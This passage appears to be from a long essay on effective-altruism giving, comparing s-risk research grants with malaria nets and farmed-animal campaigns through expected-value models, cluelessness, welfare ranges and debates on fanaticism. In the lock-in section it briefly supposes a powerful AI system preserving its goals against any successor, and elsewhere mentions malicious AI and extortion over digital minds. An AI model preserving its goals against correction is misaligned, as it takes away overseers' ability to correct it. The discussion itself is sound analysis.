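Tarsney doesn't conclude that long-run effects are worthless. He builds a model in which they fade, then calculates how fast the fading must be before near-term work wins. A funder in his example has $1 million. Public health programs would turn it into 10,000 healthy years, counting 30 per life saved. (On that count, the 80 lives above would be worth 2,400 years, and the break-even would fall to 2.4 in a billion.) The alternative is research to prevent human extinction, whose expected value he writes as

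EV = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n((t − t_l)s)] × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of each future year, from a starting point 1,000 years from now until a final date t_f.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability that civilization survives the next 1,000 years | 2 in 100 trillion |
| v_e | Value of civilization on Earth, per year | 6 billion healthy years |
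| v_s | Value of civilization at each settled star, per year | 300 million healthy years |
| s, t_l | Speed of space settlement, and when it begins | A tenth of the speed of light, at the starting point |
| n | Number of stars within the distance reached by year t | From astronomers' estimates |
| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the effect | Varied |
| t_f | Final date | 100 trillion years, when the last stars burn out |

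Tarsney deliberately sets p low. He assumes that if humanity spent all its labor for 1,000 years on survival, its chance of surviving would rise by only one percentage point. He then assigns $1 million a share of that increase in proportion to the labor it buys.

The crucial variable is r, the annual rate of events that would end the research's effect. If the research saves civilization, a later war may destroy it anyway. If civilization dies out because nobody funded the research, another intelligent species may eventually take its place. After either event, it no longer makes a difference whether the research was funded. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by year t. If r is one in 1,000 a year, the effect has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

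With these inputs, extinction research beats public health if canceling events happen less than once every 7,400 years on average (r below about 0.000135). If humanity never leaves the solar system, they must happen less than once every 83 million years (r below 0.000000012). Tarsney finds the first threshold plausible but not obvious and the second extremely demanding. But the second depends heavily on his cautious choices for the other inputs. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, and the solar system comes to hold a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold rises to one event every 170 years (r of 0.006).

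Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. Assuming space settlement, the research is worth about a millionth as much as the health programs if r is one in 100 a year, but 47 million times as much if r is one in a million a year. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of the first rate and gives the second a 0.1 percent chance should value the research at about 47,000 times the health programs, because the unlikely case accounts for almost all of the expected value. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but that its advantage may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

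### Putting s-risk work into the model

Tarsney designed the model for any attempt to make a lasting difference, but p, r and the values have to change with the project. For s-risk work, p is the fall in the probability that the world enters a state of vast suffering. If the number of sufferers stays constant, the expected benefit simplifies to

suffering prevented ≈ p × number suffering at any time ÷ r

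A billion sufferers and an r of one in 1,000 give the 10^12 years used earlier. If canceling events instead happen roughly once a decade, the total falls to 10^10 years and the break-even rises to 4 in 10 million. If they happen once in a million years, the total is 10^15 years and the break-even is 4 in a trillion. Estimates of an s-risk's size therefore include a guess about how long it would last.

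r may be higher for s-risks than for extinction. An extinct species doesn't come back, and Tarsney thinks replacements would arise at most once in a million years. A society that causes vast suffering might reform, collapse or die out, which would end the suffering even without the grant. A society that avoids one s-risk could also fall into another later. The case for s-risk work is much stronger if the suffering would come from a stable system that nobody could reform or overthrow.

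The model also assumes that p is positive. Tarsney grants that p could be negative, but he assumes that people would fund only projects they judge to be helpful. A more basic criticism of longtermism is that people have no good grounds for that judgment.

### Not knowing even the sign

In 2016, Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness, one of which is fairly harmless. A driver who stops for a pedestrian delays the cars behind, which may change when those drivers conceive children, and so who exists for the rest of history. The consequences could be enormous, but the driver has no more reason to expect them to be bad than good, and so can ignore them.

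The other kind, complex cluelessness, arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Children saved from malaria grow up, work and have children. Their survival may lead their parents to have fewer babies, or it may make the population larger. A richer, larger population may speed up science, but also meat production, carbon emissions and the development of dangerous technology. These effects are systematic, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out, and they could easily outweigh the lives saved at first.

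A common response is to use every estimate that seems reasonable instead of a single probability. Suppose these estimates put the long-run effect of the malaria grant anywhere between 50,000 healthy years lost and 50,000 gained. Adding the 4,000 years from the children saved gives a total between −46,000 and +54,000. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) combines ranges like this with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless another has a higher expected value on every reasonable estimate. He argues that many priority rankings effective altruists have proposed are in tension with these assumptions. On the invented range, the rule would permit making the malaria grant, the s-risk grant, or neither.

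Anthony DiGiovanni, who also wrote CLR's beginner's guide, made the problem harder with his 2025 essays on unawareness. They concern outcomes nobody has thought of, rather than known outcomes whose probabilities are hard to judge. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, they couldn't have assigned any probability to ozone damage, because nobody had thought of it.

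A researcher might list every known way a bargaining policy for AI could help or harm, and find a net benefit of 10 units. If the possibilities missing from the list could add anything from −100 to +100, the total lies between −90 and +110. Having no reason to expect harm from the missing possibilities doesn't justify assuming that they average out to zero. The listed items also aren't a random sample of all the possibilities, since people think of some kinds of outcome more easily than others. Further research makes the list longer without showing how much is still missing.

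DiGiovanni therefore argues that both expected-value estimates and informal best guesses should be too indeterminate to show which actions are impartially better. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* called for replies through a 2026 essay contest because the argument had drawn little public response and no definitive critique.

The argument applies to malaria nets as well, because only the first few decades of their effects are at all predictable. A donor therefore can't avoid it by calling nets the safer choice. If all consequences count equally, the unknown effects are as much of a problem for GiveWell as for CLR.

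Health charities do have better protection against unforeseen effects over short periods. One Coefficient Giving grant pays for an antibiotic that reduced child deaths by roughly 14 percent in a large randomized trial. A trial that counts all deaths includes those from side effects nobody predicted, as long as they occur during the trial. A proposal about how powerful AI systems should bargain in 2050 can't be tested this way, because nobody can yet observe the outcome that matters.

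Critics of DiGiovanni's view can point out that people constantly act without knowing every possibility, and that careful people seem to do better than careless ones. This is good evidence about consequences that appear soon enough to observe, but weaker evidence about effects thousands of years away, which nobody has been able to check.

### Setting the unforeseeable aside

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote and CLR hosts on its website, proposes that one can still choose by "bracketing" the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest.

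Malaria prevention is clearly better than s-risk research for the 80 children, but nobody can tell which is better for any given possible person in the far future. If the donor leaves those possible people out and adds up the effects on everyone else, prevention is far better, because the research does almost nothing for anyone alive today. Kollin and colleagues accept that their approach favors helping people in the near term over longtermism, which is awkward for a charity that asks donors to fund long-term research.

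The version just described is bottom-up bracketing. It considers effects on each individual separately, so it can ignore a gain that is certain for a group but uncertain for each member. Suppose an action will help one of two people by 10 units and harm the other by 8, and we have no basis for judging which is which. It will also harm a third person by 1 unit. The total is a gain of 1 whichever person is helped. Yet under bottom-up bracketing, we set aside the effects on the first two people, count only the loss to the third, and reject the action. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that turns out better in every possible case.

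Top-down bracketing avoids that mistake. It uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the overall comparison is clear. Here, that group is all three people, who together gain 1 unit. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially (2026), compares the two versions and presents the bottom-up one as a person-centered answer to cluelessness. But the top-down version still gives the donor no answer if there is more than one largest group and different options are better for different groups.

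Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Different people drop out of each comparison, so a donor might prefer nets to vaccines because of one group, vaccines to research because of a second, and research to nets because of a third. Someone with circular preferences risks paying for each switch and ending up with the option they started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of their theory to sequences of choices avoids this trap, although it leaves the preferences circular.

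Not knowing how a choice will affect people is also a strange reason to give them no weight. Bracketing may leave out nearly everyone who will ever live, and it treats the choice as making no difference to them when it probably makes an enormous one. A defender can answer that a choice wrongs nobody if, for all anyone knows, it is as likely to be better for them as worse. How convincing that is depends on whether the far future is as hard to predict as DiGiovanni believes. If a donor has even weak evidence that a grant lowers an s-risk, bracketing gives no reason to leave out the people whom that risk threatens.

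### Lock-in and better-equipped successors

S-risk researchers have taken the difficulty of predicting the distant future seriously for years, and their main reply is that they don't need to predict it in detail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that if the world is about to enter one of several lasting states, researchers only need to know which states are more prone to s-risks and what makes each more likely. They would then have to predict events over decades rather than millennia.

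Suppose one such state has a 2 percent chance of leading to an s-risk and another has a 1 percent chance. A grant that shifts a one-in-a-million probability from the first state to the second lowers the overall risk by one in 100 million. With 10^12 years of suffering at stake, the grant prevents 10,000 years in expectation, two and a half times the value of the health grant. If the researchers have ranked the two states in the wrong order, the same grant causes 10,000 years of suffering in expectation.

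Lock-in therefore addresses Tarsney's worry better than it addresses DiGiovanni's. It makes r small, because a locked-in state resists the events that would cancel a grant's effect, but someone still has to judge correctly whether p is positive or negative. According to CLR's guide, it may be very hard to identify which states are more dangerous. The guide's most concrete candidate for lock-in is an AI system powerful enough to prevent interference. Such a system would have reason to preserve its goals, because a successor with different goals would do worse by its current standards. Keeping cruelty or spite out of the first such system seems good on most assumptions, though a particular training method could still have side effects that nobody has imagined.

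Lock-in also answers an objection Baumann raises about influence. If the future is a million times larger, it may also contain a million times as many people making decisions, each with a millionth of the influence. The larger stakes and smaller influence would then cancel out, leaving no special reason to work on the far future. This doesn't hold if people today are in an unusual position, for instance because they choose the goals of machines that will outlast them. Baumann adds that earlier generations can influence later ones but not the reverse, which gives the present some advantage even without lock-in.

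Another strategy is to leave the decisions to people who will know more, and to make sure they are willing and able to act. CLR's guide suggests promoting a norm against taking risks with immense suffering. Baumann proposes improving the state of civilization one or two centuries from now, in the hope of better results afterward. These aims require less foresight than a detailed plan for a particular s-risk, but donors still need to know which changes will help, because knowledge and stronger institutions are equally useful to later people with bad aims. And if later people are much better placed to solve the problem, a donor today may have a comparative advantage in saving lives now.

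### Investing the money and acting later

A donor could also save and invest the money to give later. Baumann calls this a particularly robust strategy because the donor can wait for better opportunities. If $400,000 earned 5 percent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $650,000 in ten years and $4.6 million in fifty.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the money can still make a difference when the donor spends it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the opportunity disappears, because a lock-in occurs or the fund fails. After ten years, there is an 82 percent chance that the opportunity remains, so the fund has an expected value of about $530,000, more than at the start. If the annual risk is 10 percent, that chance falls to 35 percent and the expected value to about $230,000. In that case, the donor would do better to give now, unless each dollar will achieve nearly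 twice as much a decade later.

AI could end the opportunity well before a fifty-year fund matures. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which CLR's guide cites, gave a median date of 2059 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many people now expect such systems much sooner, although forecasts in late 2026 still range from a few years to several decades. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving argued for spending its global health money faster, mainly because it expects more money from other donors later. Its secondary reason was that AI may be transformative "in the coming years" and, if all goes well, could make the world so rich that far fewer people need health aid.

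Short timelines weaken the case for long-term saving in both causes. A fund that pays out in 2050 is too late to help a child who dies of malaria in 2027, or to support s-risk work if an AI system has fixed its goals before the payout.

The same progress might be a reason to wait a few years before giving. If AI systems can soon do conceptual research better and more cheaply than people, a grant today buys expensive human work that machines will repeat in a few years. Suppose that in five years research costs a twentieth of what it does now, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance of the opportunity disappearing. With 5 percent interest, the money would then buy about 15 times as much research in expectation as it does today, so on these numbers a donor should wait.

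But others could also do this research cheaply. AI companies, for example, could run the same systems on the same questions, so a donor's extra studies might add little to what would have appeared anyway. The systems that can do this research may also arrive only shortly before those that can lock in their goals. If the gap is two years and companies take three to adopt a new policy, the findings will come too late. Someone also has to choose the questions and check the answers, which is hard when no experiment can settle a dispute, and harder if the AI's motives are in doubt.

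So the strongest reason to fund s-risk research now is that some of the work can't wait, such as training people who could direct a large AI research effort, or developing a policy that companies need before they deploy the systems it covers. CLR's appeal includes some work of both kinds. Conceptual studies with no deadline are easier to postpone. A donor who expects AI to do them better can hold the money for a few years, or give it to GiveWell's charities and leave the studies to later donors.

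## Helping farmed animals instead

For someone who mainly wants less suffering, campaigns for farmed animals are a closer alternative to s-risk work than malaria nets are, since much of the good that nets do is extra years of life. The campaigns, like s-risk work, reduce suffering, so comparing the two doesn't require the exchange rate w. The question is then whether a small chance of preventing immense suffering is worth more than relieving suffering that already exists.

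### What $400,000 does for farmed animals

In 2024 the charity Anima International hired two researchers to estimate how much its work in Poland achieves per dollar. One of them, Saulius Šimčikas, published these estimates for the future work of five programs:

| Program | Animals helped per dollar | Years of farmed life affected per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies keep cage-free promises | 53 | 62 |
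| Better conditions for chickens raised for meat | 253 | 28 |
| Blocking new factory farms | 504 | 55 |
| Banning fur farms | 11 | 6.3 |
| Getting retailers to sell more plant protein | 32 | 15 |
| Average, weighted by budget | 136 | 32 |

At the average rate, $400,000 would affect nearly 13 million years of animal life. An extra donation of that size may do less, because it would be a large addition to the five programs' combined budget of about $1.4 million, and Šimčikas did not examine how much more money Anima could use well.

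The results depend heavily on how long a reform lasts. For cage-free promises, Šimčikas estimated the share of hens that would be cage-free in each year and subtracted the share he would expect without any professional campaign. He then multiplied each year's difference by the chance that the promises would still matter, since cultured meat or a social collapse could make them irrelevant. Added up, the years came to 26 years of impact. Estimates by Ambitious Impact, which helps start new charities, imply only 8.8 years for similar campaigns in the Middle East. Using that figure would cut Anima's cage-free result by about two-thirds.

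The benefits are also uncertain. Almost all the expected benefit for meat chickens comes from an assumed 3 percent chance that slower-growing breeds become standard in Poland. The fur estimate relies on a 35 percent chance of a ban by the end of 2027, as forecast by people working for the ban. Many of the other inputs are also judgments by Anima's staff, who have reasons to be optimistic. And if campaigners block a farm in Poland, a company may build one in Romania instead, perhaps with worse conditions. Even so, a 3 percent chance is about 300 million times larger than the one in 10 billion that the s-risk grant achieved on its most optimistic invented figures.

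### Converting animal suffering into human terms

To compare hens with children, researchers need a common unit. They can get one by multiplying:

human-equivalent years = animal-years × chance that the species is sentient × welfare range × share of that range gained

A species' welfare range is the distance between the worst and the best its members can feel, as a fraction of the human distance. In a 2023 report, the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated that hens have about a 90 percent chance of being sentient and, if they are, an average welfare range of 0.29. Suppose a reform improves a hen's life by 5 percent of her range. Over a million hen-years, the expected benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.29 × 0.05, or about 13,000 human years, where a human year is a year's improvement across the full human range. Rethink Priorities also tried much lower welfare ranges, from 0.01 to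 0.04. At the midpoint of 0.025, the benefit falls to about 1,100 human years.

Shrimp are harder to place. The report gives them a 40 percent chance of being sentient, with an average range of 0.44 in the high case and a range of 0.001 to 0.01 in the low case. The results, in healthy human years per $1,000, vary accordingly:

| Option | High welfare ranges | Low welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
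| Cage-free campaigns | 1,132 | 73 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Cage-free campaigns do about 60 times as much good as malaria nets under the high ranges and about 4 times as much under the low ones. Stunning shrimp does twice as much good as the nets under the high ranges and a fortieth as much under the low ones.

Researchers also need to decide how bad different pains are. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, sorts pain into four categories: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. But it does not say how to weigh them against each other. Ambitious Impact treats a second of excruciating pain as equal to 12 seconds of disabling pain. Šimčikas asked people to make such trade-offs, got 43 usable answers, and used the medians to build an alternative measure, on which a second of excruciating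 pain equals an hour of disabling pain. His respondents disagreed enormously. One said "like 10 minutes" of annoying pain would be as bad as one second of excruciating pain, and another said 10,000 years.

A dollar spent on Anima's cage-free work does more than twice as much good as one spent on its meat-chicken campaign on Ambitious Impact's weights, but less than a tenth as much on Šimčikas's. Poland's caged hens already live in furnished cages, which relieve most of the disabling pain that bare battery cages cause, so going cage-free mainly spares them milder pain. Šimčikas also applied his weights to Vasco Grilo's 2024 analysis of a program that stuns shrimp before slaughter. The program came out more than 50 times as cost-effective as Anima's average, although Rethink Priorities rates stunning shrimp as about a thirtieth as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

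Counting soil animals can overturn these rankings again. Farmed animals eat crops, and a field usually holds fewer mites and nematodes than the wild land it replaced, so a reform that makes farms use more feed removes huge numbers of soil animals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar improves 50 years of hen life and prevents 50 million years of nematode life. If a nematode-year matters a millionth as much as the improvement in a hen-year, the two effects are equally large. Stunning shrimp hardly changes the amount of feed used. If nematodes have bad lives, a program that ranked first for its effect on shrimp could therefore fall to last, behind programs that turn more wild land into fields. If nematodes have good lives, the programs that remove them do harm. Nobody knows whether their lives are good or bad, so cluelessness about side effects can be a problem even for a donor who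 considers only the next year.

### What the s-risk grant has to beat

At Rethink Priorities' rates, $400,000 for cage-free campaigns is worth about 450,000 human years with high welfare ranges and 29,000 with low ones. If we again assume that the s-risk would involve 10^15 years of severe suffering, and that preventing one such year is worth as much as one healthy year, the s-risk grant has to lower the probability by 4.5 in 10 billion to match the campaigns with high ranges, or by 0.3 in 10 billion with low ones. In its most optimistic version, the grant lowers the probability by 1 in 10 billion, so it does less good than the campaigns with high ranges and more with low ones.

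A disagreement about the minds of hens can therefore decide whether s-risk work does more good than helping farmed animals. It matters less if the s-risk would consist of the suffering of animals like hens, on factory farms spread over many planets, because lower welfare ranges would then reduce the value of both options by the same proportion. Giving extra weight to extreme pain is less likely to affect both options equally. Someone who cares far more about extreme pain than mild pain should favor whichever option prevents more extreme pain, and by that standard a grant to prevent torture by a malicious AI system would become more valuable relative to a campaign for larger cages.

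### Three possible futures

Baumann explains the worst-case focus, the last of his three premises, with a model of three possible futures. In the first, technology and better morals have ended severe suffering. In the second, there is about as much suffering as today, factory farms or something like them still exist, and nobody helps wild animals. In the third, there is suffering on an astronomical scale.

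Let the astronomical future contain k times as much suffering as the present-level one. One project moves a probability of δ from the astronomical future to the present-level one, and another moves a probability of ε from the present-level future to the suffering-free one. The project aimed at the worst case prevents more suffering if

δ × (k − 1) > ε

Suppose an s-risk grant lowers the probability of an astronomically bad future by 1 in 10 billion, and a rival project raises the probability of a suffering-free future by 1 in a million. The two prevent the same amount of expected suffering if the astronomically bad future is about 10,000 times as bad as the present. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the rival project prevents ten times as much as the grant. If it is a million times as bad, the grant prevents 100 times as much as the rival.

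Baumann thinks a future catastrophe would probably exceed anything seen so far by many orders of magnitude, and that it is hard to argue for a probability low enough to offset its scale. He adds that even a future confined to Earth could hold vast numbers of sentient beings. But the less likely an outcome is, the less a project can reduce its probability. Suppose a future with suffering at its present level has a 50 percent chance, one with astronomical suffering has a 0.1 percent chance, and each project removes the same fraction of its target's probability. The astronomical future would then have to contain more than about 500 times as much suffering for the s-risk project to prevent more suffering in expectation.

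Intuition may mislead people when they compare helping farmed animals with reducing s-risks. Many feel that cutting suffering from 10 units to 0 achieves more than cutting it from 100 to 90, although both prevent 10 units. This bias would make ending suffering on today's scale look better than it is. People could also have an illusion of control over distant catastrophes, which would make reducing s-risks look better than it is.

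Anima's campaigns don't fit the model well, because most of their benefits come within a few decades, whichever long-run future follows. The model can help a donor who has already decided to reduce long-run suffering choose which futures to target, but it doesn't show that the donor should postpone helping hens.

### Where most of the expected suffering lies

The worst futures might be so improbable that most expected suffering lies in ordinary ones. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann suggests that future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how much powerful groups cooperate and what values they hold. Multiplying many such factors produces a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are fairly small and a few are enormous. Its parameter σ measures how widely the outcomes spread.

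The share of expected suffering that falls in the worst 1 percent of futures is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, also measures how concentrated the suffering is. It runs from 0, if every outcome contains the same amount, to 1, if a single outcome contains all of it.

| σ | Outcome at the edge of the worst 1 percent, compared with the median | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent |
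|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 105 times | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 0.97 | 75% |

A donor who thought only about the worst 1 percent of futures would ignore 91 percent of the expected suffering at σ = 1, but only 25 percent at σ = 3.

Baumann looks at how concentrated other harms are, without claiming to know σ. War deaths seem to be concentrated in a few enormous events, which makes preventing the worst wars a plausible priority. Police spend much, but not all, of their effort on the worst crimes. Factory farming may not dominate today's causes of suffering as clearly as people assume, because industrial fishing and insect farming also affect vast numbers of animals. He concludes that a significant part of the available resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

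His own remarks are consistent with a stronger conclusion. He doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between possible states of the world. If the middle 95 percent of outcomes spanned six orders of magnitude, σ would be about 3.5, and the worst 1 percent would contain nearly 90 percent of expected suffering. If that range held 99.9 percent of outcomes, σ would be about 2.1, and the worst 1 percent would contain about 40 percent. Nobody has the data to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

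Even a high share wouldn't settle where to give. Some futures may contain so much suffering because it's hard to prevent there. The worst outcome may also be one that nobody has imagined, so a donor can believe that the worst cases dominate and still prefer work that helps in many futures to a bet on one scenario.

### Whether this is Pascal's wager

Daniel denied that the case for s-risks was a version of Pascal's wager. He added that Pascal had no basis for thinking one kind of hell more probable than another. In his notes for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he also suggests that people underestimate the probability of unprecedented events because they judge it by how easily an example comes to mind.

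These points concern the probability of an s-risk, and a donor's effect on that probability is much smaller. People act on some tiny chances, as when they fasten a seatbelt for a short drive, but over a lifetime of driving, wearing one removes a risk that is no longer tiny. We can add up the effects of s-risk work in the same way. CLR and CRS together spend about $2 million a year, which equals five grants of $400,000, or 500 grants over a century. If each grant lowered the risk by 1 in 10 billion, all 500 would lower it by 1 in 20 million. If the century of work instead lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, each grant's share would be 1 in 5 million, and giving would be more like wearing a seatbelt.

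If the total stays tiny, the case for the grant relies on fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines this as the claim that for any sure benefit, and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the sure one. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into an exotic form of matter on which minds might run forever. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favors the research, and Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition.

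Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the idea for disasters, saying that however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of something far worse can be worse still. A donor who compares helping hens with reducing s-risks has to accept or reject this version.

### What it costs to refuse long shots

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living, and dies that night.

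They also describe a version with suffering, which starts with a chance below 1 in 10^21 of 10^50,000 years of agony. Most people would accept a very slightly higher chance if the agony lasted a tenth as long. If they keep accepting such trades, they end with one year of agony for certain, and have agreed that this is better than the tiny risk they started with. A donor who reasons the same way would leave a large amount of present suffering in place to avoid a vast enough s-risk, however improbable.

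There are three ways to respond. One can accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can be timid and refuse some swap that offers much less suffering for a trivially higher risk. Or one can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many goods, but think their arguments against timidity are especially strong when applied to suffering.

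People usually justify timidity by saying that value has a limit, so that beyond some point more suffering hardly makes things worse. It is hard to see why a victim's agony would matter less because others are in agony too. A limit also makes choices depend on events nobody can affect. Suppose the badness of x years of suffering is x ÷ (x + 10^12), which never exceeds 1. If there is no other suffering in the universe, a catastrophe that causes 10^12 years of suffering raises the total badness from 0 to 0.5. If distant planets already contain 10^15 years of suffering, the same catastrophe adds only about a millionth. A donor would then need to know how much suffering those planets contain before choosing a charity. Wilkinson makes the same objection with the people of ancient Egypt, whose lives could change which option is better today.

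Wilkinson also thinks we should distrust our intuitions about tiny probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as with a one in a million chance. Russell has raised objections to Beckstead and Thomas's argument from remote events and to one of Wilkinson's arguments. Tarsney, whose model appeared in the last section, once hoped to draw a principled line between ordinary gambles and Pascalian ones. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), he based choices on stochastic dominance, under which one option beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), however, he concluded that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

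Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that they rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every guaranteed finite one. A donor who followed such a theory might have to stop funding work on both hens and s-risks and fund whatever had the best chance of an infinite payoff. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), thinks people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradoxes, as they have for most of history, without being irrational. This would let the donor avoid the paradox, but it doesn't settle when the donor should stop calculating.

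### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggested it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox. In that game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite because each doubling of the prize offsets the halving of its probability. Someone who maximized expected value would pay any price to play and would almost certainly end up poor.

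A cutoff of one in a billion would rule out the s-risk grant, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference. But if 100 donors each gave the same amount and their effects added up, their combined chance would be 1 in 100 million, which is above the cutoff. Under the rule, each donor should refuse even though the group should give. Similarly, in a lottery where each of a trillion tickets has a one in a trillion chance of winning, every possible result falls below the cutoff, although one of them is sure to happen. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a way to recognize such cases, and that some ways of doing so lead back to the fanatical verdicts.

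Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more narrowly that people sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero and then maximize expected value over the remaining possibilities. This argument suits research grants better than lotteries, because we can calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning a lottery by counting the tickets. The 1 in 10 billion figure for the s-risk grant came from multiplying four invented numbers, and evidence for such a figure might support zero, or a small increase in risk, just as well.

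### Two kinds of caution

A donor can also reject expected value without ignoring any probability, by giving extra weight to bad results. Whether this favors s-risk work depends on which results count as bad.

Some cautious people want above all to avoid a terrible world. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of 10 units of suffering and a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units. An animal charity would remove 1 unit in either case. An s-risk charity would lower the chance of the terrible case from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, which removes about 0.5 units in expectation. The animal charity therefore prevents more suffering in expectation. But if cautious people measure the badness of each outcome as the square of its suffering, the animal charity reduces expected badness by about 39 and the s-risk charity by about 500.

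Other cautious people worry that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. A research grant might have an 80 percent chance of no effect, an 11 percent chance of preventing 100 units of suffering and a 9 percent chance of causing 50. Its expected benefit would be 11 − 4.5, or 6.5 units, which is better than a sure benefit of 5. If the donor counts harm double, the expected benefit falls to 2 units, and the sure benefit is better. If the donor counts harm triple, the grant is worse than doing nothing.

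Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern when it compared animal and health charities with 12 hypothetical projects against existential risk, each costing $100 million. It counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Without risk aversion, most of the projects it considered plausible beat malaria nets, several by a factor of ten or more. With even slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm, every project that had a 45 percent chance of backfiring if it had any effect became worse than doing nothing. Projects for which that chance was only 10 percent stayed worthwhile under small to moderate aversion, but even low levels brought most of the plausible ones to within a factor of ten of malaria nets and of cage-free campaigns, assuming low welfare ranges for hens.

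These projects were not s-risk grants, but the result applies to any research that could either help or harm. It also counts against some animal work. If shrimp have only a 40 percent chance of being sentient, there is a 60 percent chance that money spent on stunning them helps nobody.

A donor with a milder form of caution judges a grant by how it changes the probability of a catastrophe, rather than by whether it turns out to have prevented one. In Rethink Priorities' model, the projects most likely to lower the risk kept a high value under this attitude. An s-risk donor who shares it can accept never learning whether the grant mattered, but still needs good reason to think that it lowered the risk.

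Wanting to make a difference oneself can leave the world worse off. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either relieve 1 unit of suffering for certain or take an independent 1 percent chance of relieving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they relieve 1,000 units. If they all gamble, they relieve 2,000 on average and are very likely to relieve more than 1,000, though about 990 of them achieve nothing. A donor who cares about the victims rather than about personal success should gamble. This argument for gambling is weaker for s-risk grants, because their results aren't independent. They may all fail if the theory behind them is wrong.

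### Whether animal campaigns also lower s-risks

A donor might not have to choose between farmed animals and s-risk reduction if helping hens also made an s-risk less likely. Baumann regards the growth of factory farming as a possible blueprint for catastrophes involving artificial minds. *New book on s-risks* (Baumann, 2022) introduces a book that discusses moral advocacy as one way to reduce s-risks. People who learn to take a hen's suffering seriously may later do the same for a digital mind. Advocates call this widening the moral circle, and it could matter most for minds that can't speak for themselves. Daniel warned that the first sentient AI systems might be "voiceless", so their makers could cause suffering without noticing.

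How much this is worth depends on how much suffering the s-risk would involve. If it would involve 10^15 years, the most optimistic s-risk grant prevents 100,000 years of suffering in expectation. Assuming hens have low welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns prevent the equivalent of 29,000 years, so to match the grant they would also need to reduce the s-risk by about 70 percent as much as it does. If the s-risk would involve 10^20 years, the direct benefit to hens is negligible by comparison, and the campaigns do more good only if they reduce s-risks more than research designed to reduce them.

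Šimčikas left indirect effects of this kind out of his estimates, and some of what he reports suggests that concern doesn't spread easily. He thinks there has probably been no progress, even in rich countries, for farmed species such as ducks and sheep that haven't had their own campaigns. If campaigns for hens don't lead people to care about ducks, we shouldn't assume that they will lead people to care about software. His observation can't rule out a slower change in values that appears decades later.

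Wider concern could also backfire. An agent that threatens to torture digital minds gains power over people only if they care about those minds, so a larger moral circle gives extortionists more potential victims. CLR's warning about AI systems trained to care about suffering applies here too, since one error could reverse the goal. And people who come to value wild animals may want to preserve nature as it is, including its suffering, or even spread it to other planets.

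A donor who hopes to widen moral concern may have to fund different campaigns from those that spare the most animals per dollar. Anima's work against new factory farms, for example, is its most cost-effective program on both sets of pain weights. But it succeeds by helping residents object to a farm's effects on their own neighborhood, and they can win without becoming more concerned about chickens.

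## Preventing human extinction instead

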